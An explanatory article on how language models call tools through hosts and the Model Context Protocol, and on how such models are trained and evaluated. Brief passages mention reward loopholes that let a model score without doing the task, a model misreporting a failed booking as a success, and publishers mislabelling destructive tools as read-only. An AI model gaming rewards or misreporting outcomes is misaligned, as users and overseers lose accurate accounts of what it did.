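# Tool use by language models and open marketplaces of actions

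## How a language model acts through an API

A language model is a program that, on its own, can only take in text and produce more text. It can draft a note asking a dentist for a later appointment, but it cannot send the note, look at the practice's diary or find out what day it is. Developers get around this limit by giving the model tools. Ordinary software checks the model's output for requests, written in an agreed format, to run a function. It then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text.

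*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function that runs outside the model and that the model uses by writing out the function's name and inputs. Many tools rely on an API, or application programming interface, which is the documented way for one program to request a service from another. Weather services, banks, email providers and many booking systems have APIs. The host is the application that runs the model, shows it the tools, and carries out or refuses its calls. ChatGPT, Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor are hosts.

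### One request, from start to finish

A language model only requests the use of a tool, and other software runs it. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes this as a contract in which the developer defines the available operations and their inputs, and the model chooses when to request one. The model receives the tool's description and results, but never its code. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own machines instead of leaving it to the developer, but the model still only makes the request.

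Suppose that on Saturday 5 December 2026 someone types a request into a host: move my dentist's appointment on Tuesday to Thursday afternoon, as late as possible. The host sends the model this sentence, the date, and the definitions of three tools: `find_appointments`, `list_free_slots` and `move_appointment`. The definition of `move_appointment` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "move_appointment",
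  "description": "Moves an appointment to a free slot. Gives up the old slot at once.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "appointment_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The number that find_appointments returns"
      },
      "new_start": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "New date and time, such as 2026-12-10T09:00"
      }
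    },
    "required": ["appointment_id", "new_start"]
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a way of writing labelled values that programs can process and people can read. `name` is the word the model must write to pick this tool. `description` is in plain English, and the model relies mostly on it to judge what the tool does and when to use it. Here it includes a warning about the old slot. `inputSchema` defines the inputs: `object` means a group of labelled values, `properties` lists them, `string` means that each is a piece of text, and `required` lists the inputs that every call must include.

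The model cannot fill in this form yet, because nothing in the conversation gives the appointment's number or the free slots. So it first writes a call to `find_appointments`, and the host returns the number A-4471 for Tuesday at 10:00. It then calls `list_free_slots` for Thursday and gets back 14:00 and 15:30. The user asked for the latest time, so the third call reads:

```json
{
  "id": "call_3",
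  "name": "move_appointment",
  "input": {
    "appointment_id": "A-4471",
    "new_start": "2026-12-10T15:30"
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists these fields for a call: `name` identifies the tool, `input` contains the values, and `id` is a label that lets the host match the result to the call, which matters when a model makes several calls at the same time.

At this point nothing has happened to the appointment. The host holds a piece of text. It can check that the tool exists, that both inputs are there and that the user permits this kind of action, and it can show the user the call and wait for a yes. Only then does it contact the booking system. In this case another patient has been quicker:

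```json
{
  "tool_use_id": "call_3",
  "is_error": true,
  "content": "15:30 on 10 December is no longer free. Still free: 14:00."
}
```

`tool_use_id` repeats the label of the call, `is_error` marks the attempt as a failure, and `content` holds the text for the model to read. A good error message like this one helps the model decide what to do next. The model might take 14:00, which is still Thursday afternoon, or stop and ask the user, who may have had a reason for wanting a late slot. The format doesn't determine which is right. If the model takes 14:00, it writes a fourth call, the host runs it, and the booking system confirms. The model then ends the cycle by writing an ordinary sentence to the user instead of another call.

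OpenAI documents the same cycle for its models, also in five steps: send the request with the tools, receive a call, run it, send back the result, and receive either an answer or more calls. In the basic version, the host resends the whole conversation each time, including earlier calls and results, because the model has no other record of them. An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, reading each result and choosing the next step. Its tool results enter the same stream of text as the user's instructions. All its actions pass through the host, which is software that somebody else controls, so the host is the obvious place to stop a bad call.

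The example's tool definition follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the predominant open standard for connecting hosts to tools. *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers them, states that there "should" always be a human who can refuse a call. Specifications use "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements, so a host without the confirmation step can still conform to the standard.

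### Why a common protocol matters

Someone has to write the code that connects the host to the dentist's booking system. According to *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a host that wanted ten services, such as GitHub, Slack and Google Drive, needed ten separate connectors, and the makers of a new service had to write one for every host they hoped to reach. Connecting M hosts to N services this way takes M × N connectors. If they all use one protocol, each host and each service implements it once, for a total of M + N implementations. With 10 hosts and 1,000 services, a shared protocol reduces the total from 10,000 to 1,010. Adding another service then requires one implementation instead of ten connectors.

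A thousand services is a realistic number. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the directory for Claude alone listed over 950 MCP servers in July. But the arithmetic slightly overstates the protocol's benefit. M × N is the maximum number of connectors, and nobody wanted every service in every host. The connector is also only part of the work. The user or the host's owner must still decide whether to trust the service, someone must log in to it, and the model must make sense of its tools.

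Developers reached this arrangement in stages. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) distinguishes a period of custom code, then one of plugin systems that belonged to a single company, such as the ChatGPT plugins of 2023, and then the open standard. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 as a single protocol to replace the piecemeal connections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it in early 2025, as *A2ABreak* (2026) recounts, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit home for shared software. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, put downloads of its software kits at more than 700 million in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in the same month of 2025. (Automated systems fetch the same kit over and over, so the figure tracks developers' activity better than it tracks what agents do.)

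The service's side of the connection is an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools to any host that supports MCP. It can run on the user's own computer or remotely. The dentist's software supplier might write one that translates each incoming call into a request to the booking system's API. The host creates a small component called a client for each server it connects to. Model Context Protocol specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and that no server can access another. The dentist's server receives the appointment number and the new time, but not the user's reason for preferring Thursday. However, anything the model writes into an input goes to the server, so the specification advises hosts to show users the inputs before sending them.

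### A request that stands alone

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026; Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, schedule the next for 30 March 2027. Under it, a host first sends a `tools/list` request to learn what a server offers, and the server replies with definitions like the one above. The successful call in the dentist example would then travel from host to server in this form:

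```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "move_appointment",
    "arguments": {
      "appointment_id": "A-4471",
      "new_start": "2026-12-10T14:00"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "home-assistant-app",
        "version": "3.2"
      },
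      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": {}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

`jsonrpc` names the older, general message format that MCP builds on. `id` numbers the request so that the reply can carry the same number, and `method` gives the kind of request. Inside `params`, `name` and `arguments` hold the tool and inputs the model chose. The host adds the `_meta` block, which gives the protocol version, the name of the host's software, and its capabilities. Here, `elicitation` means that the host can ask the user a question during a call. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the version and capabilities on every request. The software's name is optional, and servers should not rely on it for security because nobody verifies it.

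Repeating this information in every request lets any copy of a server answer it. Under the November 2025 version, a host first had to identify itself and open a session. The server issued a session number, and every later request carried that number. The operator of a busy service runs many copies of its server behind a program that spreads requests among them. A session tied each host to the copy that had opened it, unless the operator built a session store for all the copies to share. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate removed both the introduction and the session, making the protocol stateless, which means that each request contains everything a server needs to interpret it.

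The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement describes a related change that requires web requests to repeat the method and the tool's name in their headers, the short lines before a message's body. A company's network equipment can then count or block calls to a particular tool without reading the body.

Many services still have to remember things between calls. If the dentist's server could hold the 14:00 slot for ten minutes, it would return an identifier for the hold, and the model would copy that identifier into its next call. The protocol's maintainers found this better than a hidden session because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. However, the model has to copy the identifier correctly for the task to continue. Where users log in, the server should also check on each call that the caller is allowed to use the identifier, since having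 it doesn't prove permission.

The same principle applies when a server needs something from the user partway through a call, such as consent to a late-change fee. The server returns a response that marks more input as required and includes the question, rather than keeping the connection open. The host shows the question to the user, then sends the original call again with the answer included. A server may request input only while it is handling a request from the host, so no question should reach the user unprompted.

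### What a tool does, and how much it opens up

`list_free_slots` and `move_appointment` look nearly identical on the page, but a mistake with `move_appointment` can lose the appointment, while one with `list_free_slots` only wastes a moment. Wang and colleagues sort tools by this kind of difference into perception, action and computation. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) uses nearly the same division to classify 177,436 publicly available tools. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the conversation. This scheme follows a taxonomy from CAISI, the AI standards centre within the US government agency NIST. CAISI consulted about 140 experts at a workshop on classifying agents' tools.

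Stein also separates narrow-purpose tools, which reach one constrained service, from general-purpose tools, which open an unrestricted environment such as the web or a whole computer. Stein's examples show how the two distinctions cross:

| | Perceive | Reason | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
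| General-purpose | Search the internet | Audit any website for accessibility | Operate a computer with mouse clicks |

Neither distinction is perfectly sharp. Wang and colleagues note that a single database tool can do a calculation, look up a record or add a new one, depending on the command the model writes, so they let a tool belong to several classes. Stein used a language model to give each tool one label and had people check a sample. Fourteen experts agreed with the model's choice between perceiving, reasoning and acting 81% of the time, with a score of 0.7 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Six experts agreed with its choice between narrow and general purpose 72% of the time, with a score of only 0.3. We can therefore be more confident in counts of action tools than in counts of general-purpose tools.

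The second distinction is still the more awkward one for anyone who has to control an agent. A host can attach a sensible rule to `move_appointment`, such as always asking the user first, but it is harder to write a rule for a tool that clicks a mouse button, because the same click can open a page, pay a bill or delete an account. A general tool can also replace a narrow one. An agent with a web browser may be able to move the appointment on the practice's website, even if nobody has built an MCP server for dentists.

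So it is not obvious how much a large supply of specialised tools is worth. What do tools of any kind add to a model? In an open action marketplace, anyone may publish tools, and agents find them, call them and, if necessary, pay for them as they work. What does such a marketplace add beyond a browser and a shorter list of tools that a company has reviewed? What can go wrong, either because a stranger wrote the tool or because the model chose the wrong call?

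## Training a model to call tools and writing tools it can call

For a tool call to work, one team has to train the model to write calls, and another, often at a different company, has to write a tool definition the model can follow. Early training methods gave models good examples of calls to imitate. Current methods also have models attempt whole tasks in simulated services and reward them for succeeding.

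### Toolformer and its filter

In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. They wrote only a handful of sample calls for each tool. The model then inserted candidate calls into ordinary web text, and the researchers ran them all and discarded those that didn't help.

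"Help" has an exact meaning here. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is a number that gets smaller as the model gives more probability to the words that really follow. At each candidate call, the researchers measured the loss on the next five words or word pieces, with the nearest counting most. They did this three times: with no call, with the call but no result, and with the call and its result. They kept the call only if

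min(L_no call, L_call only) − L_call and result ≥ τ

where τ is the required margin. It was 1.0 by default, and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which produced fewer examples.

One web page in the data gives the Nile's approximate length as 6,853 kilometres. Just before the number, the model inserted a question about the Nile's length, and the tool answered "6,853 km". The improvement in loss was 2.08, so the call stayed. The paper gives only that difference, which could come from, for example, losses of 2.90 with no call, 2.70 with the question alone and 0.62 with the question and answer (2.70 − 0.62 = 2.08). If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the words that followed became about eight times as probable on average. If the comparison left out the loss with the question alone, a call could get credit for a hint that the model had written into its own question.

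In another passage, where 85 patients (23%) were admitted to hospital, the model's call divided 85 by 23 and returned 3.70. The text continued with a different percentage. The call scored −0.02, and the filter dropped it.

The filter scores a call by how much it helps the model predict the text that follows, which is an imperfect measure of usefulness. It gave 0.92 to a search for "Fast train success" that returned irrelevant facts about a pop song, but only 0.33 to a sensible calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt". The method still worked well for its time, raising GPT-J's score on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 7.5 to 40.4. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0.

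Toolformer can't use a new API until someone writes sample calls, runs the model over a large body of text again and retrains it. For example, more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. If an input to an existing API is renamed, the model will presumably keep using the old name until it is retrained. Toolformer also can't feed one tool's output into another, because the researchers generated the training calls for each tool separately.

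### Learning to read the documentation

An alternative is to give the model a tool's documentation when it uses the tool and train it to follow that documentation. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Gorilla* with documentation for 1,645 API calls from three public libraries of machine-learning models. They fine-tuned (trained further) a small open model, LLaMA-7B, on requests paired with the right call. For some versions of the model, they also attached the relevant documentation to each request.

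Their scoring separates two mistakes that are easy to lump together. An invented call matches nothing in the catalogue, while a wrong call names a real entry that doesn't fit the request. The share of invented calls fell a great deal:

| Share of calls that were invented | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no documentation | 36.6% | 78.7% |
| Gorilla, no documentation | 7.0% | 5.4% |
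| GPT-4, correct page supplied | 0.5% | 38.0% |
| Gorilla, correct page supplied | 0% | 1.9% |

GPT-4 is now a very old model, so the table is better evidence about the method than about current rates. Fewer inventions also didn't mean that everything was right. Even with the correct page, about a third of Gorilla's Torch Hub calls went to a real but wrong entry. (The test compared the structure of each call with the catalogue and didn't run it.)

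Gorilla could follow some changes to an API without retraining. When the researchers edited the documentation to point to a newer component or a different repository, the model's calls changed to match. They show this with examples but don't give a success rate. Accuracy also depends on the search that retrieves the documentation. When the model was given the results of a simple keyword search instead of the correct page, its accuracy on TensorFlow Hub dropped from 94.2% to 41.9%. Most of the bad calls were to real entries that didn't fit (55.3% of all calls), and hardly any were invented. The version trained with documentation got no calls right without it.

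Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, applied the idea to a much larger and messier collection. They started with 53,190 APIs on RapidAPI, a commercial marketplace, and kept 16,464 after filtering out unreliable ones. ChatGPT wrote tasks for these APIs and then made 469,585 real calls to look for solutions. Letting it abandon one approach and back up to try another raised its success rate from 35.3% to 63.8%. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 126,486 tasks with successful solutions.

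The most relevant result concerns tools that were absent from training. On tasks that needed one tool, the trained model passed 57% of new tasks with familiar tools, 61% with unfamiliar tools in familiar categories, and 62% with tools from entirely new categories. It had only the documentation to go on for the unfamiliar ones. So a model can learn the general skill of reading a definition and writing a call, and doesn't need examples for every API. (ChatGPT did the grading, and agreed with human graders 87.1% of the time.)

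But reading doesn't help a model call a service that is no longer available. When *StableToolBench* (2024) rechecked the same collection, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. The rest failed mostly because the API was unavailable, and sometimes because the caller lacked authorisation. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) cites this kind of instability as the reason most tests of tool use rely on simulated APIs.

### Practice in simulated services

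Imitation tends to produce a model about as good as its teacher. Qin and colleagues' model passed 66.7% of tasks on average, and its teacher, ChatGPT, passed 64.8%. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts rather than a teacher's solutions. A checker scores the outcome of each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. This takes many thousands of attempts, which a dentist wouldn't allow on a real appointment calendar, so developers build simulated services, usually called environments.

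*DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes an automated way to make tools and tasks that use them. An agent gathers data on a subject such as travel and stores it in a database. It writes tools that query the database, then a simple task, a solution and a program that checks solutions. The solution may reach the data only through the tools, which guarantees that the tools are enough to solve the task. The agent then makes the task harder in steps, adding tools if necessary.

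One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must total under 350 yuan, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost under 120 yuan. Finding such a plan takes a lot of searching, but checking one is easy. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

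The arithmetic of training explains why tasks that the model never solves are useless. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had the model try each task 16 times and scored each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training makes the calls in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

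In this study a completed task earned 1.0, a partly completed one 0.1, and other outcomes 0. A badly formatted call ended the attempt with a score of −1. Code compared the database before and after each attempt, and a second language model used that comparison and the record of the attempt to decide whether the task had been completed. Relying on code alone gave worse results, partly because the environments were faulty. Two other language models inspected a sample of 100 environments. One found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%, though many bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs.

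The researchers generated 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and trained on 526 of the environments. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on a standard test of function calling. On MCP-Universe, which uses real MCP servers, it improved from 6.7% to only 11.2%. The variety of environments mattered a great deal. Training a smaller model on ten environments made it much worse than not training it, while training on 100 helped and training on 526 helped more. The researchers suspect that the model trained on ten environments overfit, meaning it learned the quirks of the training examples instead of a general skill.

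*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a similar pattern in a much larger model. Reinforcement learning on the invented tasks alone improved the model's results on three tests whose tools were new to it, while reinforcement learning on coding and web search alone did not. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) had language models simulate 73,883 tools. Models trained on recorded attempts to use these tools improved on several tests, including some with real APIs.

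Practice with invented tools prepares a model for new tools in general, but it doesn't teach the model how any particular service works. *ToolSpace* (2026) points out that an invented tool's inputs may not work like those of any real tool, so it builds environments from real tool definitions and records of real calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) instead runs 20 working MCP servers and resets them for each attempt, which exposes the model to failures that a file of stored answers would miss, such as an expired coupon or an insufficient balance.

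When a real API changes, a developer can also train against the new version. *MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts any existing MCP server as a training environment without special code. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek now collects cases in which the model failed when the company's employees used it, and rebuilds them as environments. Separate agents then check new tasks for errors and for loopholes that would let a model earn the reward without doing the task.

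### Repairing a bad definition

Most people who publish a tool have no influence over how anyone trains a model. What they control is the definition. Suppose the dentist's software supplier wants to offer new bookings as well as changes, and writes this:

```json
{
  "name": "process",
  "description": "The best tool for anything to do with teeth.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
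      "data": { "type": "string" },
      "time": { "type": "string" },
      "chat_history": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

The format is valid, and almost everything else is wrong. OpenAI's *Plugins*, the company's guidelines for publishers, covers most of the faults.

OpenAI recommends naming tools in plain language, ideally with a verb. `book_appointment` is a better name than `process`, which could refer to a payment, a form or a patient.

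The **description** praises the tool without explaining what it does, and it encourages the model to call the tool whenever somebody mentions a toothache. OpenAI's store forbids such praise, which can also bias a model's choice between competing tools. The new description should state what the tool does, including any side effects. If the booking system texts the patient a confirmation, for example, the description should say so. It also helps to mention what the tool doesn't do, so that the model doesn't confuse it with `move_appointment`, which is listed beside it.

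Nobody could guess what belongs in the `data` input. The supplier should replace it with a patient number and a treatment, and give the treatment a fixed list of permitted values. The `time` input needs an example of the expected format, because "Thursday at two" and "2026-12-10T14:00" are both strings. The supplier should also remove `chat_history`, because the tool doesn't need it and OpenAI tells publishers not to request whole conversations "just in case".

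The model also reads a tool's **error messages**, although they aren't part of the tool's definition. A message such as "The start time is in the past; today is 5 December 2026" shows the model what to correct, which it couldn't learn from "Error 400".

**Retries.** The booking system may record an appointment but lose the connection before its reply arrives. This looks to the host like a failed call, and if the model tries again, the patient may end up with two appointments. A common solution is to send the same label with every attempt at a given booking. When the server receives a label it has already handled, it returns the first result instead of booking again. OpenAI asks publishers to make tools safe to retry where possible, and otherwise to warn that a retry may repeat the effect.

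With these repairs, the definition becomes:

```json
{
  "name": "book_appointment",
  "description": "Books one new appointment and texts the patient a confirmation. Does not move or cancel existing appointments. If a call times out, retry with the same request_id to avoid booking twice.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "patient_id": {
        "type": "string",
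        "description": "The patient's number at the practice"
      },
      "treatment": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["check-up", "cleaning", "filling"]
      },
      "start": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A slot from list_free_slots, such as 2026-12-10T14:00"
      },
      "request_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A new label for each booking; reuse it only for retries"
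      }
    },
    "required": ["patient_id", "treatment", "start", "request_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

`enum` lists the permitted values, and `additionalProperties: false` rules out inputs that the definition doesn't mention. The promise about retries is only text, so the supplier still has to write the code that recognises a repeated label.

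### Labels that the publisher chooses

The last block holds three MCP labels that help a host decide how carefully to treat a tool. `readOnlyHint` is true for a tool that only retrieves information, such as `list_free_slots`. `destructiveHint` marks a tool that can delete or overwrite something. It should be true for `move_appointment`, which gives up the old slot at once, but false for a tool that only adds a new booking. `openWorldHint` marks a tool that reaches outside systems, accounts or the public, and it should be true here because of the text message. A host might run read-only tools freely and ask the user before running a destructive one.

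Publishers assign these labels to their own tools. The format includes no check of the labels against the code, which the host usually can't access, so a publisher could mark a tool that deletes records as read-only, by mistake or on purpose. OpenAI requires a written justification for each label and reports that wrong or missing labels are a common cause of rejection, which suggests that honest mistakes are frequent. An open registry may have no reviewer to catch them.

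A false "read-only" label is more dangerous than a false "destructive" one, because it may lead the host to delete something without asking the user, while a false "destructive" label only leads to an unnecessary question. A cautious host can therefore accept any label that calls for more care, and accept one that calls for less only when there are other reasons to trust the publisher.

### How a single call goes wrong

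A call can fail in several ways even when the model is trained to call tools and the tool has a good definition, and a host that checks calls against the definition will catch only some of these failures.

| Fault | Example at the dentist's | Does checking the definition catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The user wants to move an appointment, and the model books a second one | No |
| Invented parameter | The model adds `"urgent": true` | Yes, if the definition forbids extra inputs |
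| Missing parameter | The model leaves out the treatment | Yes, if the definition requires it |
| Wrong value | The model picks a free slot on the wrong Thursday | Only if the value breaks a stated rule |
| Needless call | The user asks what a filling is, and the model looks up free slots | No |
| Hidden error | The server reports success although the booking failed | No |

Fan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MCPToolBench++*, collected real cases by running about 1,500 tasks on MCP servers for maps, payments, web browsing and other uses. In one, a model left out a required web address. In another, it supplied a latitude and longitude outside the possible range. A finance tool rejected the stock symbol "3690.HK" with the market "HK", perhaps because it accepts only the number. Some calls returned an empty list, which is especially hard to interpret because it might mean that there is nothing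 to find or that the model searched for the wrong thing.

The study scored each call on whether the model chose the expected tool and inputs, and again on whether running the call gave the expected result. For web browsing, the best-scoring model got 0.89 on the first measure and 0.29 on the second. For files on a computer, the same model got 0.91 and 0.87. The models are more than a year old, but much of the gap in web browsing comes from the services. In web search, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 both scored about 0.73 for writing calls, but 0.62 and 0.37 when the calls ran. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude more often choosing a Google search tool that failed less than the alternatives.

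They also logged a hidden error. A map server failed to turn an address into coordinates but returned the code 200, which means success on the web, with a message that contained `"success": false` and explained the failure. A host that checks only the code will record a success, and a model that overlooks the explanation may tell the user that the request succeeded. The publisher can prevent this by marking such a result as an error. The host can't rely on publishers to do this, so it should check the outcome of important actions separately, for example by looking up a newly booked appointment.

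Needless tool calls come partly from training. The 8-billion-parameter model's score for resisting hallucinated calls fell from 76.4 to 70.8 after it trained in the invented environments of *Agent World Model*. Wang, Xu and colleagues suspect the cause was their reward, which always encouraged tool use and penalised refusals. Toolformer's tendency to call tools could be adjusted with a setting. By default, the model called a tool for 40.3% of one set of factual questions, mostly ones it would have struggled with unaided. When Schick and colleagues let it start a call whenever that was among its ten most likely next steps, it called a tool for 98.1% of the questions and its score rose from 47.8 to 53.5. The higher score justifies the extra calls if a needless one is only a quick look-up, but not if it books an appointment.

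## Measuring what tools add to a model

A correct tool call adds little if the model would have done just as well without it. To measure what tools add, researchers give the same model the same tasks with and without tools and compare the results. It's easy to unintentionally change something else between the two runs.

A model with tools also tends to work for longer, which can change its score even if the tools contribute nothing. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives costs for FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code changes are good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" effort setting. At the maximum setting it cost $44.70 and scored lower than at the setting just below. A fair comparison therefore gives the runs with and without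 tools the same limit, either in dollars or in tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes). Reporting scores at several limits is better still, since tools may help more on a large budget than on a small one.

Search creates another problem because the questions in well-known tests are often on the web along with their answers, so a model with a search tool can look up an answer instead of working it out. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results on a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, describes the company's precautions. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. A second model then read the record of every attempt and flagged any in which the model seemed to have found the answers, and confirmed cases counted as wrong. These precautions are sensible, but Anthropic could only block the sites it knew about.

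It also matters whether a tool supplies information the model lacks, does computation the model does badly (such as finding a time that suits five people over three months), or takes action. There are mathematical results about the benefits of information and computation. Most published scores measure some mixture of those two, but action has to be tested differently.

### Computation within a length limit

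Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to explain why a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, makes the model better at mathematics. Their first theorem concerns a solution that includes a random string of m bits (zeros and ones), which the tool can supply and the model can only guess. A guess is right with probability 2^−m, so

P(solution without tool) = P(solution with tool) × 2^−m

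If m is 20 and the model succeeds half the time with the tool, it succeeds about once in two million attempts without the tool, which is practically never.

The theorem assumes that the underlying model is the same in both cases, that the tool always gives the same answer to the same call, and that there is no way to work out the string. The last assumption is the strongest, because real functions that produce random-looking strings, such as SHA-256, follow published algorithms, and a model could in principle carry one out by writing enough steps.

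Lin and Xu's second theorem is about how much a model would have to write to do a program's work in plain text. Suppose a model has to check every number from 1 to n. A program can do this with a loop of a few dozen tokens, whatever n is. In plain text, the model has to write out each check. If each check takes c tokens and the model can handle at most B tokens, it can't finish once n exceeds B ÷ c. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, that model can handle a million tokens at once. At ten tokens per check, it could check at most 100,000 numbers in plain text, while the loop could check ten million.

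This result assumes that solving a problem in text takes more tokens as the problem grows, while the program for solving it stays the same length. It also applies only to particular methods, so a model may still reach the answer in text by a shorter one. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time would take far too much text, but the formula n(n + 1) ÷ 2 gives the total in one line. The limit counts only tokens and ignores running time, so it treats a program that would run for a century the same as an equally long one that finishes in a second.

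To test the theory, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They compared it with the original model, which used only text. The table gives the share of 512 very hard problems that each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
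|---|---|---|---|
| With Python | 51.3% | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Text only | 35.9% | 55.7% | 68.4% |

The gap between the model with and without the interpreter hardly narrows with more attempts, so the interpreter does more than help the model find solutions it would have reached by trying again. Even on problems that depend more on insight than on a standard algorithm, the interpreter raised the success rate by about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts. On some of these problems, the model used code to test a guess before trying to prove it.

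Only the Python version had the extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. The training probably accounts for part of the gap at one attempt. This is less of a concern at 256 attempts, where the original model is a fairly strong baseline. Earlier studies found that this kind of training, when applied to text alone, often improves a model's first attempt but leaves it behind the original when both get many attempts.

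With 256 attempts, the Python version solved 15.4% of the problems that the text-only model never solved, counted as a share of the whole set, but it failed on 1.8% that the text-only model did solve. In theory it should lose nothing, since it can always ignore the interpreter. But Lin and Xu's proof shows only that each text solution keeps some probability, and that probability may be very small. Training a model to reach for a tool can make it less likely to find a solution that doesn't need one. (With so few losses, some may also be bad luck.)

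### Facts in the weights and facts looked up

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store the information the model can use without looking it up. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares storing facts in the weights with retrieving them from a database. Each fact in the study consists of a name, an attribute such as birthplace, and a value such as United Kingdom.

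A model that must recall every fact from its weights provably needs a number of parameters that grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. With a suitable look-up tool, some model of fixed size can answer correctly no matter how many people the database covers.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter under ideal training, with other estimates as high as 3.6. At 2 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Picking one of 200 equally likely countries takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. So even if the model stored nothing else, including any knowledge of English, it could hold the countries of birth of at most about two billion people.

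The first theorem requires perfect recall and applies most directly to unrelated facts. Odonnat (2026), in a talk on the work, showed that smaller models are enough when facts are correlated, for example if most people in a family were born in the same country. The second theorem assumes that the database is right and that the tool returns the correct entry. It proves that a suitable model exists, but not that training will produce one.

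In experiments, models usually did learn to look facts up with a tool, given enough training examples. When models had to memorise the facts, the smallest model that could recall at least 95% of them grew steadily with the number of facts. With a look-up tool, the size needed levelled off. But on small sets of facts, even models with the tool tended to memorise the answers, and they did badly when given a new database. They learned to write proper queries only when there were too many facts to memorise easily.

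Training new facts into existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters also made them worse at HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. Teaching them to use the database largely avoided this and took far fewer training steps.

A model may not be able to use a fact it has memorised. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on one statement could recite it but often couldn't apply it or combine it with other facts. Training on varied wordings helped, but eight times as much training on the same statement didn't. Some facts also change too often to be worth memorising. A dentist's free slots change whenever somebody books, so a model that learned them last month would be wrong today.

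### Scores with and without tools

Different tools help with different tests, which makes their benefits hard to compare. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation a model would need to improve as much without the technique. They reviewed published results for tools, better prompts and other techniques. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

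One way to measure what a tool adds is to estimate how much extra training would improve the model by the same amount. Toolformer, for example, let a small model beat one about 25 times larger at arithmetic. But the estimate depends on the task, so no single figure can describe a tool's value. A calculator may help as much as an enormous amount of training on arithmetic problems, yet not help at all with translation.

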